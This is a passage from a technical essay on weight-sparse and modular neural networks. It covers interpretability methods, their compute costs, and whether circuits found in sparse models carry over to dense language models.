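- **L0:** λ times the number of nonzero weights.
- **Nuclear norm:** λ · Σσ, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which encourages low rank.
- **Connection length:** λ · Σ d·|w|, where d is the distance between the two neurons that a weight connects.
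- **Module links:** λ · Σ|w|, counting only weights between neurons in different modules.

To see how they differ, take three layers with 64 inputs and 64 outputs. One copies each input to the output directly opposite, with a weight of 1. Another also copies every input, but to the outputs in a random order. The last has a weight of 1/64 everywhere, so every output is the average of all the inputs. With λ = 1, the penalties are:

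| Penalty | Copy | Shuffled copy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| L0 | 64 | 64 | 4,096 |
| Nuclear norm | 64 | 64 | 1 |
| Connection length | 6.4 | about 49 | 49 |
| Links between two halves | 0 | about 32 | 32 |

L1 regularization, which helped make image classifiers faster to verify, penalizes the total absolute size of the weights. A layer with 4,096 tiny weights can therefore have the same penalty as one with 64 large weights. L1 favours a few connections over many only when the few can do the same job with a smaller total.

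L0 does distinguish them, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so training needs a workaround such as the top-k rule in OpenAI's sparse models. L0 also doesn't depend on how the connections are arranged or how precise their weights are. It counts a weight of 0.37182 the same as a weight of 1, so a network can store extra information in the digits of its nonzero weights. An objective based on description length penalizes those digits as well.

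A low-rank penalty encourages a layer to use few directions. Developers can also limit the layer to at most r directions by writing its weight matrix as UVᵀ, where U and V each have r columns. For a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix and r = 16, this takes 65,536 numbers instead of 4.2 million. Weight decay, which penalises squared weights, already encourages low rank in attention heads because they multiply pairs of weight matrices. The smallest sum of squares for two matrices with a given product is twice the product's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values), so weight decay acts as a low-rank penalty on the product.

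Low rank helps a proof, as it did for the attention scores in Max-of-K. But the table shows that copying, one of the simplest things a layer can do, has the highest possible rank. A strong low-rank penalty would therefore damage the OV circuit in Max-of-K.

Penalising links between modules can greatly reduce the computation needed for verification. Twenty unstable ReLUs have up to 2²⁰, or about a million, on/off combinations. If they form two unconnected modules of ten whose outputs are added together, the verifier can find each module's worst case separately, checking at most 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 combinations. If small weights remain between the modules, the proof must bound their effect too. The penalty also doesn't apply to links within a module, so a network can avoid it by using only one module for all its computation. Designers must also choose the modules before training.

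### Penalising long connections

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, wanted modules to emerge without anyone choosing them. Long connections in a brain take up energy and space and cause delays. In an ordinary network, reordering the neurons in a layer changes neither the loss nor the usual penalties. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, places the neurons of each layer along a line and defines the length of a connection as

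d = A·|x − x′| + y,

where x and x′ are the two neurons' positions between 0 and 1, and y is the gap between layers. Setting A to zero turns this into an L1 penalty. The table uses A = 2 and y = 0.1, the values from their experiments with formulas, which make a connection across the whole layer 21 times as expensive as a straight one.

Gradient descent can't easily move a neuron to a better place, so every 200 steps in those experiments, the program looks for pairs of neurons in the same layer that it could swap to shorten the connections. The neurons keep their weights when swapped, so the network still computes the same function. Such swaps could turn the shuffled copy into the plain copy, cutting its penalty from about 49 to 6.4.

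The network split into two separate modules when given two formulas with no shared inputs. A network trained to do addition modulo 59 formed three modules. Removing any one of them lowered its accuracy from 100 percent to between 15 and 34 percent, so the modules work together. Liu and colleagues compare this to voting. An explanation of this network would have to cover both what each module does and how the votes combine.

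On MNIST, the method lowered accuracy from 98.5 to 98.0 percent. Liu and colleagues describe the drops in performance as modest at most, though on two of the three formula tasks the loss, which had been very low, rose to about eight and eleven times its earlier value. All the networks were small enough to train on a laptop processor in two hours or less.

Later work applied the penalty to other kinds of network. *Growing Brains* (2023) found modules in recurrent networks that were distinct in both position and function. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extended the idea to reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards, and added methods for finding the modules automatically.

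A proof doesn't depend on where the neurons are, so short connections make verification easier only if they also lead to fewer connections or more separate parts. A simple mechanism that combines distant inputs is penalized more than a complicated one whose parts are close together. The diagrams in *Seeing is Believing* can also make the networks look simpler than they are. Liu and colleagues draw every weight as a line whose thickness shows its size, and they note that the diagrams look sparse only because very thin lines are invisible. Those invisible weights are the kind of remainder that made the Max-of-K bounds loose.

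### How a network can hide its complexity

A penalty on the size of values is low for small values and doesn't force them to zero, so a network can reduce it by shrinking its tangled parts instead of untangling them.

Suppose a transformer normalises the residual stream before every layer and before the output. Halving every weight that writes to the stream halves the stream, but normalisation cancels the change. The L1 penalty on those weights also halves, even though the predictions and the mechanism stay the same.

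Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, found a similar problem with activations. They replaced the usual activation function in the MLP layers with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x),

which multiplies each neuron's value by its share of the softmax over the whole layer. This makes large values suppress small ones. The values (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature that occupies a single neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, but (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size. The network therefore has a reason to give each feature its own neuron.

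SoLU seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones that were 30 to 50 percent smaller. Adding a LayerNorm after the SoLU restored performance. Elhage and colleagues came to believe that the LayerNorm helped partly by letting superposition be "smuggled through in smaller activations." LayerNorm cancels any overall change of scale, so a feature that SoLU has shrunk because it was spread over many neurons can return to full size.

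To measure the gain in interpretability, evaluators spent one or two minutes on each neuron without knowing which model it came from. They looked for a single concept that explained at least 80 percent of the neuron's strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, they found one for about 60 percent of neurons in the SoLU models and 35 percent in ordinary models. In the largest model size, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, they found one for 42 percent and 33 percent, respectively.

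Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about this test because it checks what a neuron means only when the neuron is strongly active. SoLU encourages only strong activations to have a clear meaning, so the test couldn't detect information that the network had shifted into weak activations.

### An exact limit on active neurons

Activation sparsity comes close to what Gross wants to compress, because fewer active neurons mean less to explain on each input. A developer can encourage it with an activation penalty of λ · Σ|a|, but this has the same weakness as other soft penalties. A stricter method is to keep only the K largest activations, which OpenAI's sparse models do in a mild form.

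Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tested the strict version. Their models have five layers and 256 residual channels, and they train on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each MLP layer computes

V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in · x)),

where TopK is the gate that applies this limit. The layer has 256·M neurons. They trained a model for every combination of seven widths (M from 1 to 64) and five settings of K (8, 16, 32, 64 and no limit). This gave 35 models, seven of which are ordinary dense models. All of them used the same random seed. The gated models have dense weights too, so a neuron can still read from and write to every residual channel.

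Most of the results come from a model with M = 32 and K = 8, in which each layer has 8,192 neurons and uses eight of them per token. To score the neurons, a language model described 100 of them from the text that activated each one most. It then used each description to guess whether that neuron was active on 20 new examples. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score |
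|---|---|---|
| Dense, same loss as the gated model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the gated model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Gated, K = 8 | 8,192 | 0.866 |

The dense model with the same loss is the fairer comparison for capability, but it has only an eighth as many neurons. The gated model still scores more than twice as far above chance as the dense model of the same width, so most of the gain comes from the gate. The test chose active examples in proportion to how strongly they activated the neuron, so weak activations again counted less.

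Korznikov and colleagues also looked for circuits behind 16 individual predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98 percent. It keeps 96 percent of that probability when all but 11 MLP neurons are set to zero, and 20 percent when only those 11 are set to zero. For 15 of the 16 prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons kept at least 95 percent of the probability, and the median circuit size was 12 neurons.

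These circuits are weaker evidence than the neuron scores. They include only MLP neurons and leave the attention heads intact. Each circuit only has to work on one prompt, and the search used zero ablation, which produced misleading circuits in Drori's models. Three neurons were enough to predict "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the", but the model kept 91 percent of the word's probability without them. Korznikov and colleagues give no circuit sizes for a dense model, so it isn't clear how much the gate helped.

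To describe how width and sparsity affect the loss across all 35 models, they fitted the formula

loss = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015).

According to this formula, cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3 percent, and making the layers 2.3 times wider cancels the increase. The paper concludes that very sparse models may not have to give up performance. The formula fits well overall (R² = 0.944) but is not precise enough to settle such small effects. It predicts a loss of 1.44 for the main model, whose actual loss is 1.466, and this error is more than half the predicted effect of cutting K. The formula also implies that the loss would approach zero in a wide enough model, which can't be true because text is partly unpredictable. Greater width also has a drawback, since 23 percent of neurons were dead with M = 64 and K = 8, compared with 3.5 percent in the main model.

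In a separate experiment, Korznikov and colleagues compressed one of the main model's MLP layers by training a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the original 8,192. This reduced the number of weights from about 4.2 million to 0.5 million. The imitation was fairly accurate, with a normalised error of 0.078. When one of the original neurons is active, about 20 neurons in the dense layer account for 80 percent of that layer's average activity. Each dense neuron mixes about 150 of the original ones. One dense neuron combines four unrelated patterns, including words for body parts and expressions of time.

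The dense layer has the shorter description, but its neurons are harder to explain. This supports Gross's distinction, although a proof about the wide layer would have its own difficulty. There are about 5 × 10²⁶ ways to choose eight active neurons from 8,192, and the proof would need to show which choices can occur or treat many of them alike.

### Decomposing a finished model

A developer who doesn't want to change a model can look for a simpler description of it. Korznikov and colleagues compared two ways of doing this on their gated model, where they knew the right answer. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a layer's output from a few features, and a transcoder learns to predict the output from the layer's input. They gave both methods the correct number of features and the correct K. On average, the closest transcoder feature had a cosine similarity of 0.709 with a neuron's true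 output vector, where 1 is a perfect match. For the autoencoder, the average was 0.465. Neither method recovered the layer's parts exactly, even in these favourable conditions.

Parameter decomposition works on a network's weights instead of a layer's outputs. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) defines a network's mechanisms as the components that give the shortest description of its behaviour on each input. The components should add up to the original weights, each should be simple, and the network should use as few as possible on any one input. The original method used gradients to estimate which components mattered. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) kept the same aims but tested components by randomly ablating them.

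Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a later version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The model's weights stay fixed while the method does the following:

1. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces plus a remainder that should be small.
2. A second network estimates how important each piece is at each token, from 0 to 1.
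3. The method weakens the unimportant pieces, sometimes by random amounts and sometimes by amounts that an adversary chooses to do the most harm, and penalises any change in the output.
4. It also penalises importance, so that the model needs as few pieces as possible.

The third step rules out decompositions that act as lookup tables, with a separate component for every training example that produces the right answer for that example alone. Such a decomposition would need only one component per input but would explain nothing. It fails because the unimportant components must be harmless in any combination.

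Rank one also turned out to be too weak a definition of "simple", because some pieces seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether their input was positive or negative. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added a penalty that separates unrelated jobs but keeps together parts that work together. For a piece that is fully important at n tokens, the penalty is proportional to n · log₂(1 + n), which is about 9,970 when n is 1,000. Splitting that piece into two that matter at 500 different tokens each lowers the total to about 8,970. If the model needs both pieces at all 1,000 tokens, splitting doubles the total.

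The result has about 10,000 pieces in use, of which 205 matter at an average token. Keeping only the pieces with any importance raises the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model reached after about 12 percent of its training. Each piece is also much less sparse than a neuron in a weight-sparse model, since it consists of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers and can read from every channel.

The decomposition is far from supporting a worst-case bound. After searching for harmful ablations for 20 steps, the adversary could change the model's predictions by a KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities) of 0.83, and after 160 steps, by 25. The pieces that the method classified as unimportant can therefore still have a very large combined effect.

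Gross told Filan that parameter decomposition and crosscoders were the most promising interpretability methods for compact proofs, because they try to explain the whole network on the whole dataset. Explaining one small behaviour often takes about as much computation as running the model on the few inputs involved, so it saves little. Bushnaq and colleagues note that their method finds a short list of the parameters used on each input, which is only a proxy for a short description of the computation, because the components can interact in complicated ways at the nonlinearities. They say nobody yet has a general measure of how simple a component's computation is.

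## What sparse training costs in capability and compute

Weight-sparse training reduces a model's capability, much as certified training gives up accuracy for provability. A model with fewer connections predicts worse, and making up for this takes a great deal of compute. Parameter decomposition avoids this loss because it leaves the model's weights fixed.

### The trade-off between loss and circuit size

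Gao and colleagues plotted their sparse models by capability and interpretability. They measured capability by pretraining loss and interpretability by the average number of edges in the pruned circuits for their 20 Python tasks. Lower is better on both measures.

Among models with the same total number of weights, lowering L0 shrinks the circuits and raises the loss. Losses range from about 0.9, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 41 percent, to about 1.3, which corresponds to about 27 percent.

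Widening the models while keeping the number of layers fixed improves the whole curve. If L0 also stays fixed, a wider model has both a lower loss and smaller circuits. In the models that Korznikov and colleagues trained, width also made up for having few active neurons. More training data tends to enlarge the circuits, so it is not a substitute for width.

The curve depends on automatic pruning, so Drori's doubts about whether pruned circuits are faithful apply to it too. Even if the curve is right, widening a model takes much more compute. Doubling the width quadruples the size of most weight matrices, and ordinary hardware takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. The trade-off therefore involves compute as well as capability and circuit size.

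This may help explain why, as Gao and colleagues report, it is still hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a model with 50 million nonzero weights has 50 billion total weights.

### Where the factor of 100 to 1,000 comes from

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability, both for training and for inference (running the finished model). They don't show a calculation, but simple arithmetic gives similar figures. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero and the hardware can't skip zeros, only one multiplication in 1,000 is useful. The sparse model then needs 1,000 times the compute of an equally capable dense model if each nonzero weight contributes as much as one weight in the dense model, or 100 times if each contributes as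 much as ten.

The sparse model needs no more useful arithmetic than the dense one. Almost all of the extra compute goes into arithmetic on zeros, which is hard to skip for several reasons.

**Hardware.** A GPU multiplies matrices in blocks. It copies a block of neighbouring weights into fast memory on the chip, where specialised circuits called Tensor Cores use each number many times. On Nvidia's H100, the Tensor Cores can do about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. The zeroing rule can leave nonzero weights anywhere in a matrix, which is called unstructured sparsity. With one nonzero weight in 1,000, a block of 128 by 256 contains about 33 of them, so there are practically no empty blocks to skip. Fetching the nonzero weights individually makes memory access irregular and usually prevents the GPU from using its Tensor Cores.

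The GPU's general-purpose circuits, called CUDA cores, can work on scattered weights but are about 16 times slower than its dense-matrix circuits. In theory, they should be faster overall once fewer than 6 percent of weights are nonzero, but Gao and colleagues found that this happens only below 1 percent. If running time falls in proportion to the number of nonzero weights from there, a matrix with one nonzero weight in 1,000 would take about a tenth as long as a dense one. That would reduce a 1,000-fold penalty to about 100-fold.

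Training needs three large multiplications per weight matrix. The forward pass multiplies activations by weights, and the backward pass multiplies error signals by weights. The third multiplies activations by error signals to get the weight gradients, so sparse weights don't make it faster. In a dense model, the three take about the same number of operations, so even if the first two took no time, training would be at most about three times faster. The optimiser uses only a few of the weight gradients, but it needs them all to choose which weights to keep.

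AdamW's optimiser state holds two moment estimates for every weight, including the zeros, so a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix with about 4,200 nonzero weights still has 8.4 million moment estimates.

When annealing reduces the number of nonzero weights linearly over the first half of training, about a quarter of the weights are nonzero on average over the whole run. Even hardware that skipped every zero without overhead could speed up training by at most a factor of four. The largest and sparsest models did better with annealing over 80 percent of training, which lowers the limit to 2.5. With Drori's exponential schedule over half of training, the limit would be about 14.

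**Dead neurons.** Dead neurons waste compute because the hardware still multiplies by their weights. Korznikov and colleagues found that 23 percent of neurons were dead in their widest and sparsest model, even though they reset rarely active neurons every 1,000 steps. Even at that rate, reviving every dead neuron would give only 1.3 times as many working neurons, a small gain next to a factor of 100.

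### What better software could recover

Gao and colleagues believe the problems specific to training are tractable. A program could estimate which gradients matter, or update its choice of connections only once every many steps, as RigL does. Simpler optimisers keep fewer moments or none, and Adafactor stores them in compressed form. Annealing could also be much faster, since quick schedules reached a similar loss.

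Some parts are already faster. Selecting the largest values took a significant share of the time because the standard software sorts them, and a binary search for the cut-off was much quicker. Tensor Cores also support 2:4 sparsity, a pattern in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. In theory this doubles the speed, but the measured gain was generally smaller.

The researchers didn't rebuild their training code around sparse operations, because that would have slowed their experiments. They doubt they can make the models drastically larger without more research on this.

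They call one limit fundamental, and it comes from chip design. A chip for dense multiplication can pass numbers between neighbouring circuits in a fixed pattern, but a chip for unstructured sparsity must be able to send any weight to any circuit. The extra wiring takes up space that could have held more multipliers. They conclude that kernels, the programs that each carry out one operation on the chip, such as a matrix multiplication, can never be as efficient for weight-sparse models as for dense ones.

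This is a good argument that sparse multiplication will always do less useful work per chip, but it doesn't show that the penalty must stay above a factor of 100. If a chip did useful multiplications at a tenth of the dense rate, and the sparse model needed no more of them than an equivalent dense model, inference would take only ten times as long. No one appears to have built such a system for language models this sparse.

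Experience with activation sparsity suggests that speed gains from sparsity will be hard to get. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, more than 99 percent of MLP neurons are inactive on an average token, and the MLP layers account for over 80 percent of the operations in larger models. But one of the three matrices in each MLP layer must still be multiplied in full to find out which neurons are active, so skipping the rest could at best roughly double the speed. With custom kernels, the measured speed-ups were at most 20.5 percent for inference and 21.9 percent for training.

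### Why moderate sparsity is much cheaper

Research on sparsity for efficiency has reached more encouraging results, at much lower sparsity. Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, trained 48 language models and 112 vision models, removing small weights gradually between 25 and 75 percent of the way through training. If S is the share of weights that are zero, N the number of nonzero weights and D the amount of training data, the loss roughly follows

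L = (a_S·(1 − S)^(b_S) + c_S) · (1/N)^(b_N) + (a_D/D)^(b_D) + c,

where the other letters are constants fitted to the results. With N fixed, more zeros lower the loss, because their positions can also store information. But c_S doesn't shrink as S rises, so the benefit levels off.

Frantar and colleagues used the fitted law to calculate how large a dense model must be to match a sparse one trained on the same data. The table gives their results for language models. The compute column is calculated for hardware that doesn't skip zeros. The last row uses Gao and colleagues' estimate for their sparse models, which is paired here with the sparsest one.

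| Weights nonzero | Dense weights matched by each nonzero weight | Compute relative to the dense equal | Average inputs per neuron, 2,048 channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.59 | 1.3× | 1,024 |
| 25% | 2.16 | 1.9× | 512 |
| 12.5% | 2.63 | 3.0× | 256 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 10 (implied) | 100× to 1,000× | 2 |

Each time the share of nonzero weights halves, the second column grows by a smaller factor. If the growth kept slowing at the same rate, the column would level off a little below 4. A model with one nonzero weight in 1,000 would then take about 270 times the compute of its dense equivalent, which is within the range Gao and colleagues give. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, and Frantar and colleagues sometimes saw slightly worse performance at 64-fold compression, so the true figure could be higher.

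Even moderate sparsity helps only after long training. If zeros take as much compute as other weights during training, a language model with half its weights set to zero outperforms a dense model with the same number of nonzero weights only after about 70 times as much training as would be compute-optimal for a dense model. Vision models need about 5 times as much.

*The Journey Matters* (2025) fits sparse and dense training with one formula by using the average number of weights over the whole run instead of the final number. This suggests that slow annealing helps because the model has more weights for longer. The formula probably doesn't extend to models that keep only one weight in 1,000. Under it, such a model annealed linearly over half of training would be equivalent to a dense model a quarter of its total size, a penalty of about 4 rather than 100 or more.

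Pruning a finished language model is harder. *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models with Moderately Unstructured Sparse Weight Matrices* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a Llama model with 7 billion weights, using two pruning methods that don't retrain it. With the better method, perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) rises from 5.47 to 6.88 at 50 percent sparsity, 10.4 at 60 percent and 68.8 at 70 percent. The 2:4 pattern, which suits the hardware, raises it to 11.3 at 50 percent sparsity.

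Lu and colleagues say that before their work, no sparse kernel could beat dense multiplication at 50 percent sparsity on GPUs with the fastest memory. One reason is that recording the positions of the nonzero weights can take as much space as the weights themselves. Their kernel fits most of the weights into the 2:4 pattern, moves most of the others into empty slots, and stores the few that remain separately. It beats dense multiplication when the model generates tokens one at a time, but not when the model processes a long prompt.

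Sparsity can also do damage that average scores don't show. *On the Utility and Effects of Efficiency in Artificial Neural Networks* (Iofinova, 2026) found that sparser vision models are more biased, largely because they become less certain about borderline cases.

These sparsity levels are useful for efficiency because they mostly remove weights the model can do without, but making a circuit readable requires removing connections that a dense model would use. With 87.5 percent of the weights at zero, a neuron in a model with 2,048 channels still takes input from 256 of them on average, which is plenty for picking out one of many overlapping directions. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tested sparse models with 98 or 99 percent of their weights at zero, and still left most of the nonzero weights unexplained.

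### What an interpretable GPT-3 would take

Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever train frontier models directly with this method. They mainly hope to train a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3. They think such a model could greatly help in developing a theory of cognition.

Training GPT-3, which dates from 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations. An interpretable model at the same level could take 100 to 1,000 times as many, or about 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶. The upper figure is more than half the largest published estimate for any training run as of September 2025, which was about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4.

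This assumes that the multiplier holds at that scale. In support of that assumption, Frantar and colleagues found that moderate sparsity has much the same effect on models of every size they tested. But if readability depends on how many connections each neuron has, the multiplier could grow. GPT-3 has 12,288 channels, so keeping to two inputs per neuron would mean about one nonzero weight in 6,000. However, the compute figure being multiplied is now lower, because developers can train a dense model as capable as GPT-3 with less compute than OpenAI used in 2020.

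Memory would also be a problem. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. If each nonzero weight in a sparse model could replace four of GPT-3's weights, the sparse model would need about 44 billion nonzero weights, roughly a thousand times the current limit. If one in 1,000 weights were nonzero, the model would have 44 trillion weights in all. Storing these and their moments at four bytes each would take about 530 terabytes, the combined memory of about 6,600 H100s. Researchers would also have to run the finished model many times to find its circuits, and each run would incur the same inference penalty.

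### Proposed ways round the cost

Gao and colleagues propose combining sparse weights with a mixture of experts. Hardware can easily skip a whole expert because the expert's weights are stored together. If a layer had 64 equally large experts and used two per token, it would need only 1/32 of the multiplications, even if the hardware didn't skip the zeros inside each expert. All 64 would still have to fit in memory. They also suggest that experts could make a model easier to interpret. They found that weight sparsity lets a model have more active neurons before features start to mix, and experts might similarly allow more nonzero weights, though this is untested.

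Another way to reduce the compute penalty is to search better for which weights should be nonzero. They believe their current method searches inefficiently. If choosing them better made each nonzero weight worth twice as many dense weights as it is now, the compute penalty would halve without new hardware.

The remaining proposal is to explain only a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception, refusal or goal-seeking. Developers could train a sparse model on that behaviour alone and connect it to an existing dense model with bridges, which are learned maps between the two models' activations. The sparse model would need far fewer weights than one that had to do everything. Frantar and colleagues likewise expect that pruning can remove more weights when a model needs only some of its original abilities. Gao and colleagues say this might not let anyone reverse engineer a whole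 frontier model, but could still support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The explanation would cover only inputs like those used in training, and would apply to the dense model only as far as the bridges are accurate.

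## Whether the results carry over to normally trained models

Nearly all the language models people use are dense, so an explanation of a weight-sparse model is most useful if it also applies to a dense one. If sparse and dense models tend to learn the same mechanisms, researchers who find a circuit in one could look for a similar circuit in the other. A particular sparse model might also stand in for a particular dense one, if the two perform matching computations in corresponding places. A guarantee proved for the sparse model might then hold for the dense model too.

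### What it takes to transfer a guarantee

Suppose a sparse model is proven to score the right closing quote at least m points above the wrong one for every prompt in a stated set. If the dense model's margin between the two quotes is always within δ of the sparse model's on these prompts, and δ is less than m, the dense model also closes all these strings correctly. A similar rule applies to average accuracy. If the sparse model is right on at least a fraction b of inputs, and the two models disagree on at most a fraction ε, the dense model is right on at least b − ε.

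Both rules need a proved value for δ or ε, and training the models to agree doesn't provide one. Training reduces an average difference, often the KL divergence between the two models' predictions. If the divergence is 5 on one input in a thousand and zero on the rest, the average is 0.005. Yet on that one input, the dense model could be certain of a token that the sparse model gives a probability of 0.7 percent.

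A random sample can estimate ε, but anyone who can sample the dense model's answers can estimate its accuracy directly, without a sparse model.

A proof that bounds the difference between the sparse and dense models is unlikely to be short. A short one could be combined with the sparse model's proof to give a short proof about the dense model, which the dense model's tangled weights make hard to find. The sparse model could still help by showing which parts of the dense computation to treat as structure. The proof would then have to bound everything else in the dense model, including its structureless noise. Hadad and colleagues proved bounds of this kind between circuits and the networks they came from, but only for small image classifiers. No one appears to have proved one between a sparse language model and a dense one.

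### Shared difficulties and shared mistakes

Gao and colleagues think it plausible that transformers of all sizes, sparse or dense, learn the same circuit motifs (recurring patterns of computation). As preliminary evidence, they found that sparse and dense models have high loss on largely the same tokens. The correlation between their per-token losses is about as strong as between those of two dense models trained from different random seeds.

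This comparison is weak evidence about mechanisms, because how hard a token is to predict depends mostly on the text. For any competent model, the name of a new variable is harder to predict than the colon after `else`. The comparison does rule out the possibility that weight sparsity produces a model with an unusual pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

The bracket-counting circuit provides a more specific test. It averages a bracket signal over the preceding tokens, so it should fail on long nested lists. Dense models of similar capability failed on them too, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the weakness isn't specific to weight-sparse models.

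The dense models could still have a different mechanism with the same weakness. Suppose a head gives one particular opening bracket an attention score 3 higher than every other token's. The bracket gets 67 percent of the attention when there are 10 other tokens but only 22 percent when there are 70. This head's signal also fades as the list grows, even though the head doesn't average over brackets. Testing the dense models with a stray bracket in a comment would help distinguish the two mechanisms, but Gao and colleagues report that attack only for the sparse model.

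Even if a dense model follows the same algorithm as a sparse one, its neurons and weights may not correspond to the sparse model's. When Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer to imitate a sparsely active one, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the original neurons. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* likewise found that almost no individual weights in dense models have a reliable explanation. A circuit from a sparse model might therefore describe what a dense model does without showing which of its neurons and weights do it.

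### Comparing circuits in sparse and dense models

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) looked directly for shared circuits. Its models predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. For example, given proofs of p and of q, a model has to prove "(p and q) or r". It must choose the left side of the "or" and then combine the two proofs. The nine tasks of this kind use randomised names and include irrelevant premises.

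Sheng and Fu trained models with eight layers and about 416 million weights. Three were dense, and the rest had 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of their weights set to zero, with three models at each level. They then improved the models with reinforcement learning and extracted circuits for each task.

To compare two circuits, they grouped the connections by layer, by the types of component at each end, and by whether those components also belong to the circuits for simpler tasks. They took the ten highest-scoring groups from each model and divided the number of groups on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists of ten that share five groups score 5/15, or 0.33. To get the chance level, they drew groups at random, with higher-scoring groups more likely to be drawn.

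| Dense model compared with | Overlap of connection groups | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of weights at zero | 0.287 | 0.215 |
| 50% at zero | 0.326 | 0.186 |
| 75% at zero | 0.163 | 0.155 |
| 90% at zero | 0.167 | 0.109 |

These figures are for prompts that both models solved, and each row compares a single pair of models. The overlap is indistinguishable from chance at 75 percent and above chance but still low at the other levels.

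Dense models trained from different seeds also had little in common by this measure, with an average overlap of 0.36. Sparse models were more consistent across seeds, with averages from 0.38 to 0.55. Sheng and Fu don't report the overlap expected by chance for these comparisons, so some of the differences could come from how many groups there were to choose from. Extracting a circuit twice from the same model gave an overlap of about 0.8, so the extraction method accounts for only a small part of the disagreement.

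Most of the measured overlap between the top attention heads in the dense and 75-percent-sparse models came from how the program broke ties. Sheng and Fu scored each of the 1,024 heads by how many of the circuit's connections pass through it, then compared the top ten in each model. The overlap was 0.67, or about eight heads in common. But many heads had equal scores, and the program ranked tied heads in numerical order, which favoured the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03, or about half a head in common.

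They also ranked the heads by how much the loss changed when they ablated each one. With this ranking, the overlap was about 0.005, the level expected by chance. This is weaker evidence of a real difference between the models than it seems. The heads in a layer can be reordered without changing what a model computes, so head 7 in one model needn't do the same job as head 7 in another. The connection groups don't depend on head numbers, so their low overlap is better evidence, though the same mechanism could still appear in a different layer.

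At a coarser level, the models look alike. In a representative example with "(p and q) or r", an attention head in each model selects a few earlier positions and copies information from them, and later MLP neurons use it to raise the scores of the right proof steps. The components that carry out these steps differ between the models. Whether the models "share a circuit" therefore depends on how detailed the description is, and a description this general would fit many transformers.

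These results may not apply to the sparsest models. A model with 2,048 channels and 75 percent of its weights at zero still has an average of 512 inputs per neuron, compared with about two in OpenAI's sparsest models. The task is also very narrow. After reinforcement learning, the dense and 75-percent-sparse models averaged 95.8 percent on familiar prompts but 0.5 percent when the irrelevant premises changed. Models this brittle may not have learned general mechanisms that the dense and sparse versions could share.

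Sheng and Fu also tried training on a wider range of prompt formats. The table gives accuracy before reinforcement learning, averaged over two test sets and three seeds.

| Weights at zero | Narrow training data | Moderately wider | Much wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (dense) | 59.3% | 58.7% | 56.4% |
| 25% | 66.6% | 55.8% | 63.7% |
| 50% | 67.3% | 54.2% | 53.5% |
| 75% | 69.9% | 60.5% | 56.7% |
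| 90% | 74.2% | 60.7% | 60.8% |

Wider training data lowered the dense models' accuracy by at most 3 points and the sparse models' accuracy by 3 to 14. The sparse models had started 7 to 15 points ahead. With the wider data, they stayed ahead in five of the eight comparisons, though usually by less, and fell behind in the other three. The two kinds of model responded differently to the same change in data, which is a reason to be cautious about using a sparse model to predict how a dense one will respond to training.

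### How a bridge works

Separately trained models can differ by accident, as the comparison across seeds shows. Gao and colleagues therefore tried training a sparse model to correspond to a particular dense model, which was already trained and remained unchanged. They connected the two with a bridge before every attention layer and every MLP layer, so a four-layer transformer has eight bridges.

Each bridge has an encoder f and a decoder g. The encoder predicts the sparse model's residual stream from the dense model's residual stream at that place. It multiplies the dense model's vector by a matrix and keeps only the entries with the largest absolute values. The decoder translates in the other direction with a single matrix. A bridge is therefore a kind of sparse autoencoder, except that its features are the channels of a working model.

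The sparse model and the bridges train together, and the loss has several parts:

1. The sparse model's ordinary loss for predicting the next token.
2. A reconstruction loss. If h_d and h_s are the dense and sparse vectors at one place, it penalises the difference between f(h_d) and h_s and the difference between g(h_s) and h_d, each relative to the size of the target.
3. A loss on hybrids that start dense. The program runs the dense model up to some place, encodes the result, and lets the sparse model finish. The loss is the KL divergence between the dense model's own predictions and the hybrid's.
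4. The same loss on hybrids that start sparse, where the program decodes the result and the dense model finishes.

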